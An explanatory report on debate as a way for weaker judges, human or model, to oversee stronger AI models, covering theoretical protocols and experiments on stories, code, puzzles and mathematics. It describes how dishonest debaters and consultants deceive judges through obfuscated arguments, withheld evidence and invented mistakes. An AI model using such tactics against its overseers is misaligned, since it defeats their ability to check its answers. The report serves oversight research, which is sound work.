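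Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test, so nobody's being able to point to the mistake is only weak evidence that there isn't one. In the physics debates, they found no such way to tell the dishonest argument from the honest one, because honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two honest arguments each contained about 30 claims when less than half expanded. When the debaters reached claims simple enough to judge, their largest disagreements were over whether something was almost 100% or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

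Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They don't report how often such arguments won, and they say the arguments were less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many other tricks. So the experiments show that the problem arises naturally in conversation, but not how common it would be between trained models.

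One analysis of AI debate concludes that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw when the argument is wrong. Suppose an argument has a million steps and the debaters can check 1,000. If a single wrong step ruins the argument, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 1% of the steps are wrong, they will almost certainly find an error in a failed argument. If they can check every step, they hardly need a debate, because both sides can write out their arguments in full for a trained model to check.

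### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by no longer asking Bob to find the mistake. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice, the prover, decides where to look more closely, and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how likely he thinks "yes" is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
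3. Bob states how likely the subclaims are, separately and in combination.
4. Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities differ from his old one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, with more points at stake each time.
6. In the last round, a human judgement shows how far off Bob's probability was.

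Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true but that they can't all be true. Alice probably picks a true one, so Bob's 90% is only a little too low. If she repeats this, he is off by about 1% in the next round. She earns points only in proportion to his errors, so she gains very little. In the older game, Bob would have had to guess which subclaim was false and would usually have lost. In the software example, he can now doubt the code until Alice supplies enough tests, even if he can't find the bug.

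Bob could use the same tactic unfairly against a true claim by being slightly too doubtful about every part of it. The protocol therefore requires the argument to be stable. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ × ε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 40 out of 60 do. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so even if errors fall in the worst possible way, the chance of losing it is at most four times each study's chance of being wrong, and ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead depended on 40 steps that all had to be right, one error would be enough to change it, and ρ would be 40.

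If an argument is unstable, Alice may lose even though she is right. But Bob can still beat false arguments on average, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety. The first version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of them found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

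The corrected theorem also requires Alice to be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument. Each claim must split into only a few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computation grows eightfold with each extra one. The debaters would therefore have to divide the 60 drug studies into small groups over several rounds, and every split would have to be stable. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ raised to the number of rounds, which is on the order of 1,000 when ρ is 4 and there are five rounds.

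The theorem also guarantees only that honest answers earn more on average, so individual verdicts may still be wrong. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the proof uses the true answers to construct that strategy, so training would have to find it some other way. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues depends on theoretical results of this kind. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* continues this work with another protocol based on the same measure of stability.

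### How much does the judge have to read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge has to inspect, in the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict. Its main result is that this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. Doubling the length therefore adds only a fixed number of bits.

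Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one, and the judge checks only that step. In the prime-number example, Alice would write a running total for each number from 0 to 15, and Bob would point to 15. The judge would read Bob's four-bit pointer, look at the totals for 14 and 15, and check whether 15 is prime. For a calculation made of simple logical operations, the judge reads the pointer, the result of one operation and its two inputs. If there are a million operations, the pointer takes 20 bits, and the result and inputs take 3.

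If every bit of a million-bit question can affect the answer, no method can use fewer than about 20 queries. The method above needs more as the calculation gets longer, and would need about 43 for a trillion operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 are enough however complex the problem is, but that number is closer to a minimum. Although 43 queries is still very few, even a short sentence of ordinary text contains hundreds of bits, and a person also has to understand it.

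The result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where to point. That assumption fails for obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list open questions, including whether the count stays low when the debaters' computing power is limited or the task involves human values, and whether debates between real language models behave this way.

### What each guarantee requires

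| Guarantee | What the task must look like | What the debaters must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 theorem | Exact rules for every step, nothing left to chance, and a short description of the state of the problem at any moment | Play perfectly, with unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate, when everyone would judge a step the same way | A complete argument that people could check step by step if they had the time | Write out the whole argument and predict people's judgements |
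| Doubly-efficient debate, when judgements vary | The same, and small shifts in people's judgements hardly change the result | The same, and predict what share of people would agree |
| Prover-estimator debate | A few subclaims at each level, with a conclusion that survives small errors in them | For the prover, answer every subclaim; for the estimator, give probabilities that the prover can't reliably fault |
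| Low Debate Query Complexity | Any problem that the 2018 theorem covers | Play perfectly, including finding the exact location of any error |

A mathematical proof thousands of pages long suits doubly-efficient debate if someone can write out every step. It is a poor fit for prover-estimator debate because one wrong step invalidates the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that in future protocols, debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. A report on quantitative easing looks more like the caffeine and drug examples. It could meet the stability condition if its conclusions rest on many studies that mostly agree, but not if they all depend on one disputed estimate.

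The theorems are less useful for choosing a holiday or deciding whether to interview Eve. The relevant facts may fit on a page, so reducing them to a short list to check saves little time. The theorems also take as given the judge's view of how much each fact matters.

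## Does debate help judges answer questions about texts they cannot read?

Debate could save a lot of work when the relevant facts are scattered through a long document. Someone who wants to know whether a contract allows early termination may need only two of its clauses, but has to read the whole contract to find them. Two debaters who have already read it can each quote the clauses that help their side. Researchers have tested this kind of debate since 2022, mostly with science fiction stories.

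### The stories and the rules

The stories come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test whether language models could understand long texts. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Writers read each text in full before writing questions about it. Other people then tried to answer the questions, some with unlimited time and some with 45 seconds to skim or search the text. About half of the questions count as hard, meaning that most people given 45 seconds got them wrong. When three people read the text and voted, they got 89.1% of the hard questions right.

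Researchers take a hard question with four possible answers, keep the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting, and assign one to each debater. Both debaters have the story, while the judge sees only what they write. Fiction suits these debates because judges rarely have an opinion beforehand. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

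Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a typical set of rules. A debate lasts three rounds. In each round, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, and they can see what their opponent wrote in earlier rounds. A program compares every quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks it as verified if it matches. Khan, Hughes and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations, as did Kenton and colleagues.

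### The first debates didn't help

In the first experiments, debate did not help judges. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus for each judge they persuaded, and it was five times as large if their answer was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers, who could open the story for only 90 seconds.

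Workers had the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made them more accurate, but they did best with the quotations and no arguments. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, many because they had found them misleading.

The writers in that experiment never replied to each other, so it left out much of what is supposed to make debate work. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. One question is about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, while in the wrong answer the masters are bounty hunters. Both original arguments include the line in which the ship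 says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. In the rebuttal, the writer points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quotes the ship as saying "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

This is a good rebuttal, but rebuttals like it did not clearly make judges more accurate overall. The judges were the 16 most accurate of 32 candidates and had up to five minutes for each decision. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance. When Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless judges were at least 75% sure, the arguments still had no significant effect.

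### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Their 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge couldn't open the story, but could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. Since the debate could always go on for another round, a debater could never be sure that a lie would go unanswered.

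Judges gave each answer a probability, and their score depended on the probability they gave the correct one. They also lost 0.05 points for every extra round, which discouraged them from waiting until the debaters had quoted most of the story. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of it on average. They wrote about 3,600 characters in a typical debate, roughly an eighth of the story's length.

Judges reached the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where they heard from only one person. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Consultancies also took longer (4.0 rounds, compared with 2.7 for debates) and revealed more of the story (5.8%). The extra evidence didn't help because the consultant chose it. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant avoided quoting the key passage, which an opponent could have quoted immediately.

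Judges were overconfident even in debates. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. The scoring rule penalized confident mistakes heavily, and a judge who immediately answered "50–50" and stopped would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates, only slightly better than this baseline, and −1.24 in consultancies, which was worse than the baseline.

The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 debated poorly and often repeated quotes. Of the text it quoted in debates, 35% had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for people. Debate is meant to protect judges from persuasive liars, but it had little room to help here because GPT-4 lied unconvincingly. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4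 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the correct one.

### Better model debaters

Khan and colleagues got much better debates out of a later model, GPT-4-Turbo. For each speech, it wrote 16 versions, and a second model that couldn't see the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Both human and model judges then did better with debate than with consultancy:

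| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Able to read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

The figure for people with no help comes from a smaller, different set of questions. The fairer comparison for people is between 78% and 88%, because both figures come from the same 47 questions.

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as debaters get more persuasive. They ranked 20 debaters by how often they persuaded a judge, with each debater defending the correct answer half of the time. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because greater persuasiveness helped the debater defending the correct answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants, however, led to less accurate judges. The debate result matters for training because developers can measure how persuasive a debater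 is without knowing the correct answers.

The trend may depend on the models. Their developers had trained them to be honest, and they often conceded when told to defend a false answer, which makes the judge look accurate. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because debaters concede less often when a long story gives them enough material to defend a wrong answer. They don't claim that the trend would hold for deceptive models.

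Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama 3 model to debate by having it argue against copies of itself over two rounds. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on earlier human verdicts and then left unchanged. Training made the debater more likely to produce speeches that the judge found convincing. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions, although the training did not reward accuracy.

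After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the stories. A similarly trained consultant tended to quote less and repeat itself more, and its training did not make judges more accurate. The debater's skill also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge it had never trained with. The consultant's carried over much less well, probably because it had learned some quirks of its own judge. Exploiting such quirks is riskier against an opponent, because an unsupported claim looks weak next to a well-supported one.

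### Why did the later experiments succeed?

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons they succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had failed: their debates could go on longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not see the story. Later results cast doubt on the first two. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were just as accurate when they couldn't ask questions, and that model judges did best after one or two rounds. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate after one round, before either debater had replied to the other, as after two.

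The debaters' skill matters, since GPT-4's debates were no better than its consultancies. But the writers in the 2022 experiments were also skilled. The researchers rated a sample of their arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, so the hidden story is the most likely explanation. Judges who can't see the story have to rely on the debaters instead of searching the text for the answer themselves.

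The later experiments also used a different comparison, which made it much easier for debate to come out ahead. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped judges who already had the relevant quotations and some time with the story. The later experiments compared debate with consultancy, where one side controls all the evidence, or with no help at all.

### Did the judges need the arguments?

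If debate succeeds because the judge cannot read the story, it may simply be a way of finding the right quotations. Elasky and colleagues object that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, so part of it probably comes from retrieving evidence rather than from checking claims better.

Quite a lot of evidence suggests that quotations help judges more than arguments do. Khan and colleagues had debaters only argue, only quote, or do both. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when it saw only quotations and least accurately when it saw only arguments, because debaters can defend a wrong answer more easily in their own words. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. In the 2022 results, too, quotations helped and arguments didn't.

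Arnesen and colleagues separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of letting them reply. They had two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and varied how the judge read them:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, with separate verdicts that are then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side | 75% |
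| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gain came from letting judges hear and compare a case for each answer. Replies account for at most the last two points, and perhaps less, because the debaters were also trained differently from the consultants. Debaters do reply to each other in the transcripts. In a debate about why a family is travelling through space, one debater quotes a plan to have many children as proof that the family are missionaries, and the other objects that the passage doesn't mention religion. But Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that such objections affected the verdict. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work largely through refutation.

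Still, having an opponent affects which quotations the judge sees. Michael's human consultants quoted more than the debaters did, but the judges they advised were less accurate. A debater has a reason to look for the passage that the other side would prefer to leave out, and training made Arnesen's debaters quote more. A neutral search program might find such passages just as well, but none of these experiments compared debate with one. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long texts, found that most QuALITY questions can be solved by extracting a few paragraphs from the story, which gives some reason to think a search program would be enough.

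In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a model judge with no help and one that could read the story. A judge who can read the story has little need for debate. Khan and colleagues also tried debates on ten standard tests where nothing was hidden from the judge, which was the same model as the debaters. The judge generally did worse after a debate than when it answered alone.

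*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the hidden text an artificial barrier and a poor substitute for a difference in ability. The barrier is artificial for model judges, since Arnesen's small debater could already take in 262,000 tokens at once, enough for about 50 of these stories. But a lawyer with 2,000 pages of records and one afternoon can't read everything, and getting the right five passages would be a great help even if the arguments around them added nothing. The retrieval objection is therefore a weak one against using debate to answer questions about long documents, but a much stronger one against the claim that success on QuALITY shows a weaker judge can check a stronger model's reasoning.

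### Reports, contracts and records

Debates about real documents would also need verified quotations, and Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates that have them. Quotations are easy to check against a text, but their program ignored punctuation, which is harmless in science fiction and risky in a contract. Their model judges also sometimes accepted unverified quotations after being told not to, so deleting such quotations would be safer than labeling them.

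A genuine quotation can still mislead if an exception appears 40 pages later. The judge then depends on the other debater to find the exception, so both debaters need the complete document and must know it well. Even good debaters miss evidence. In 46% of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In Khan's debates between models, 67% of the mistaken verdicts involved a poor choice of quotations by the debater with the correct answer.

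Passages short enough to quote also have to be able to support the answer. People who had read the QuALITY texts thought that answering about a quarter of the hard questions required at least a third of the text. In a quarter of the debates that Khan's human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. *L-Eval* includes some questions that no extract could settle, such as how many sentences a story contains. If a debater claims that a contract has no clause allowing early termination, the judge has to rely on the opponent's failure to find one, as with the claim about US presidents and AI research.

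Summaries are harder still, because a debater can expose a contradiction by quoting the report, but omissions are harder to expose, as with the 100-page report on quantitative easing. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) applies debate to the easier part, checking whether a summary is faithful, meaning that its source supports every fact in it. A faithful summary can still omit the most important finding. Several models start with randomly assigned positions on whether the summary is faithful and argue for up to a fixed number of rounds. The debate ends early if they all agree, so it partly resembles a discussion among equals. If they still disagree after the last round, a further step decides.

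More recent results also suggest some caution about extending the QuALITY findings to other texts. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports debates between models of many strengths, using rules based on those of Kenton and colleagues. The strength of the debaters and the judge affected the results on QuALITY but made little difference on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The paper also compares debate with three other oversight games. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate did best for a given difference in strength, but all four games became less reliable as the overseen model became stronger relative to its overseer. This is less encouraging than Khan's finding that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

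One of the two answers in these experiments was always correct, but in a real dispute about a document, both may be wrong. The reader of a real report may also have strong views about its subject, which nobody has about an unfamiliar science fiction story. Michael and colleagues note that they didn't test this.

An organisation could reduce some of these risks by using debate to decide which documents people should read in full. In Khan's experiment, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Staff could accept the confident verdicts and read the source for the other 35%. This would save most of the reading, but about one in 17 accepted verdicts would still be wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for sorting old correspondence but is probably too high for signing contracts.

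## Does debate help a weaker judge check mathematics, code and logic?

The judges in the story experiments lacked information. Someone checking a proof or a program can usually see all of it but may lack the skill to find the mistake. A debater then has to make the judge understand something already visible, because there is no hidden text to quote.

### The first mistake in a long proof

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. The other, Bob, replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of the terms involved mean, so the debaters continue until they disagree about a step small enough for the judge to check. That step might involve free functors, but the judge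 can check it without knowing any category theory.

Alice has to name the first mistake because otherwise, each time Bob justified a statement, she could reject whatever he had relied on. By calling Lemma 23.8 the first mistake, she accepts everything before it, so Bob can use Theorem 14.2 without defending it.

This rule demands a lot of Alice. If Theorem 14.2 is false and she misses it, Bob can win by correctly deriving the lemma from it, although the proof is wrong. Bob has to be able to justify any step of a correct proof. The judge has to reason reliably with unfamiliar words, which Irving and colleagues expected to make readers uneasy. They asked whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but has a hidden flaw. Even the functor example leaves room for such a flaw. Mathematicians call left adjoints unique only "up to isomorphism", meaning that two of them may differ in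 ways that don't matter, and a judge who doesn't know this can't tell whether a debater is using "unique" in two senses.

### When software can do the checking

Proof checkers such as Lean now check every step of any proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to locate the first mistake or persuade a judge. Both of the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Aaronson described came with Lean versions.

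Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. A person still has to decide whether that statement means what mathematicians intended, and debate could help. For example, a critic who thinks a definition is too broad could describe an object that fits it but shouldn't. Debate could also help with proofs that nobody has formalised, and with arguments that nobody knows how to formalise, such as the case for one experimental design over another.

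Tests play a similar role for programs, but they are less reliable than Lean. Elasky and colleagues found this when they ran debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python programming tasks. In one task, the instructions said that a series of dates should include both the start and end dates. January 1 to January 10 is ten days by that rule, and both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, but the test expected nine.

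The researchers had AI models review the debate transcripts alongside the instructions and tests, and the models flagged 646 of the tasks as flawed. After further review, the researchers changed 768 tasks and excluded four. The process also found nine of the ten publicly reported bugs they compared it with, without access to the reports. Debate is therefore useful even where tests exist, because when two capable debaters agree and still fail the test, that is a reason to check the test. But the researchers didn't check how many of these flaws a model would have found without the transcripts.

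### An early test across many subjects

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tried debate on nine sets of 128 questions each. In three sets, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, as in the story experiments. The judge saw the same material as the debaters in the other six, which covered mathematics, artificial logic puzzles, very difficult science questions, college-level questions on many subjects, questions chosen to draw false answers, and college-level questions that included images.

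Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four models are far behind current ones. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it also judged the image questions, and those results can't show whether debate helps a weaker judge.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every set of questions. Debate gave little or no advantage over a judge answering alone when nothing was hidden from the judge. Changing the number of turns, or letting the judge reason before answering, made little difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges lacked practice, because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge arguments. They suggest training judges for the task and repeating the experiments with people.

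### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

A method can beat consultancy just because consultancy is a weak baseline. When researchers assign the consultant's answer, a model that can solve the problem often has to argue for an answer it would not have given. In 2024, on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer.

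The choice of consultancy baseline can decide whether debate looks useful. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems. A judge who always trusts the model would be right 70% of the time in open consultancy, but only 50% of the time when researchers assign the answers it argues for. If debate made the judge right 65% of the time, it would beat assigned consultancy by 15 percentage points but fall 5 points short of open consultancy.

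In open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues' judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues also ran open debates, in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. With an opponent present, judges accepted wrong choices much less often than in consultancy, and correct choices slightly less often.

Assigned consultancy is still useful because ordering a consultant to argue for an answer it knows is wrong shows how badly a deceptive model could mislead the judge. Open consultancy instead shows what happens when a model that is trying to be right makes a mistake.

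### Debates about programs and puzzles

The most detailed evidence comes from experiments that Elasky and colleagues published in May 2026, using 976 programming competition problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct.

One model, the proposer, wrote a solution. The same model, acting as critic, read the solution and said whether it agreed and why. Both then wrote two rounds of speeches. A weaker model read everything and decided whether the solution was correct, without being able to run the program. Debate was compared with open consultancy, where the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

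Accuracy is a misleading measure here because most solutions were correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give the example of a judge who endorses everything that Claude Opus 4.6 writes about the puzzles. That judge would be right 61% of the time without checking anything. They therefore measure macro-F1, which combines three calculations:

1. Precision for wrong solutions is the share of solutions the judge called wrong that really were wrong. Recall is the share of all wrong solutions that the judge called wrong.
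2. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.
3. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for wrong solutions and the F1 for correct ones.

A judge that endorses every solution gets an F1 score of 0.76 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.38. A perfect judge gets 1. In the table, one point is 0.01.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over open consultancy |
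|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

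Debate helped three of the five pairs by a wide margin. The puzzle results are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles, and the true gain for the Gemini pair could plausibly be from 6 to 23 points. But when Elasky and colleagues tried a second consultant with the two Qwen pairs, it made no clear difference to one judge and made the other worse.

Most of the improvement came from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen pair, wrong endorsements fell from 16.0% of all verdicts in consultancy to 8.7% in debate, while wrong rejections hardly changed. In the Opus pair, the judge, Opus 4.5, wrongly rejected a correct solution in 21.0% of its verdicts when it saw only the answer, probably because it couldn't work out the rule. Hearing Opus 4.6 explain the rule cut this to 2.5%, but wrong endorsements rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. Adding a critic lowered wrong endorsements to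 18.5% without increasing wrong rejections.

### How much of the gain was real?

The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on instructing the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own checks. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the judge did much better in consultancy and about as well as before in debate. They also tested a judge as strong as the debaters.

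| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (could be chance) |

About half of the original gain came from instructions that had made the comparison worse, so 7.3 points is the better estimate for this pair. The researchers didn't repeat the puzzle debates with simpler instructions, so those gains could be overestimated for the same reason. But simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores with and without a critic, so they aren't always better.

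A stronger judge gained nearly as much from consultancy as from debate, so a developer who trusted the stronger model to judge could do almost as well without a critic. Debate is more useful when developers don't trust the stronger model to judge, or when the judge is a person and can't be upgraded.

Julian Michael, who led one of the story experiments, raised two further objections in a comment on the post. Macro-F1 is higher for a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split between "correct" and "wrong", even if the judge is guessing. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who randomly calls half of them correct scores 0.50, and one who randomly calls 90% of them correct scores about 0.40. Debate could therefore raise the score just by making the judge less agreeable. Elasky and colleagues replied that this could explain only about one point of the gain for the larger Qwen pair. Plain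 accuracy also rose by 7.6 percentage points for that pair, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus.

Michael also objected that the format was closer to a grader with some extra structure than to an adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win if the solution was correct and the critic said so. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format isn't adversarial. So their results show that a critic who is trying to be right can help a weaker judge, but not whether debate would protect the judge from a critic who is trying to deceive it.

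### When does a critic help?

Every model in the experiment was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the models in the pairs that gained nothing. According to Elasky and colleagues, the successful pairs differed from the rest by meeting two requirements: the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

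They measured the first part by comparing the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. In the three successful pairs, the critic scored clearly higher. With gpt-oss it scored slightly lower than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair the scores differed by only 0.7 points, so the critic could give these judges almost no help.

For the second part, Claude Opus read the transcripts and noted whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program on an example. The successful judges had done so in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they reached after hearing a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. It apparently relied on the criticism instead of checking. No person reviewed these labels, though labelling errors alone are unlikely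 to explain differences this large.

In one programming problem, a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program had to build a tree, a set of points that branch out from a root, with a given number of points and a given total of subtree sizes. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points in it, including the point itself and all those below it. With three points, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program would also accept a request for 3. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples in the problem, which all worked, and endorsed the program. After the critic explained why small totals were impossible, the judge tried a new example with three points, found that the program gave a tree with the wrong total, and rejected the program.

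In another problem, the gpt-oss critic correctly pointed out that the program printed 4 when the input was 0 and should have printed 1. The judge incorrectly replied that the program had a special rule for 0, and endorsed the program with 99% confidence.

Critics also invented mistakes. They rejected correct programs in 3.0% to 10.7% of all debates about programs, but rejected correct puzzle answers in less than 2%. Elasky and colleagues think the rates differ because a false account of what a program does can sound plausible to a judge who can't run it, while anyone can check a false rule against several example grids. One critic traced a correct program but forgot to update a counter, and repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission.

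There is some reason to doubt the second part of the condition, even for the successful pairs. In their later post, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some drop is expected because critics are more often wrong about hard problems, but the researchers conclude that the judge was probably "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. A judge can write out a check and still agree with whatever the critic said. If the judge does this, debate is about as reliable as the critic, which is fine for catching honest mistakes but little help against a dishonest critic. The condition is plausible but needs more testing, since the evidence covers only five pairs of models.

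### Mathematics problems

Elasky and colleagues originally left mathematics out because checking a final answer doesn't show whether anyone checked the reasoning. In one trial debate, the critic approved a proof-like argument whose crucial step nobody had verified, though the final answer happened to be right. In another, the critic said it had confirmed an answer of 300 to a problem about sharing candy, but that answer was wrong.

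They added mathematics problems in June 2026, still marking only the final answer. On these problems, it makes a large difference whether the comparison is with consultancy or with a judge who sees only the solution:

| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
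| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the two larger pairs as successes, for a total of five out of eight pairs across all subjects. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it saw only the solution, without any arguments. The consultant had misled it, and the critic only corrected for that. Compared with showing judges only the solution, debate raised scores by about 5 to 19 points for four of the eight pairs, and made almost no difference or lowered the score for the other four.

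The solutions to these problems are far shorter than the proof that Irving and colleagues imagined. They fit in a model's input many times over, so the judge could read every line, and no debater had to narrow a dispute from thousands of pages to one step.

### Are rebuttals worth having?

In the experiments on programs and puzzles, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94–99% of the time. For the larger Qwen pair, a full debate cost about 6 cents per problem and a single criticism about 2 cents, assuming that the solution already existed. Anyone who only wants a second opinion on a program could ask for one independent criticism.

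Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in 2026 when it tested whether the solutions that win debates are correct. For each of 28 questions, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results and scored them. The researchers could then take the highest-scoring solution from a larger or smaller set of candidates and check whether it was correct. Selecting solutions this way imitates the pressure of training at a small fraction of the cost, though it still cost about $500 per question.

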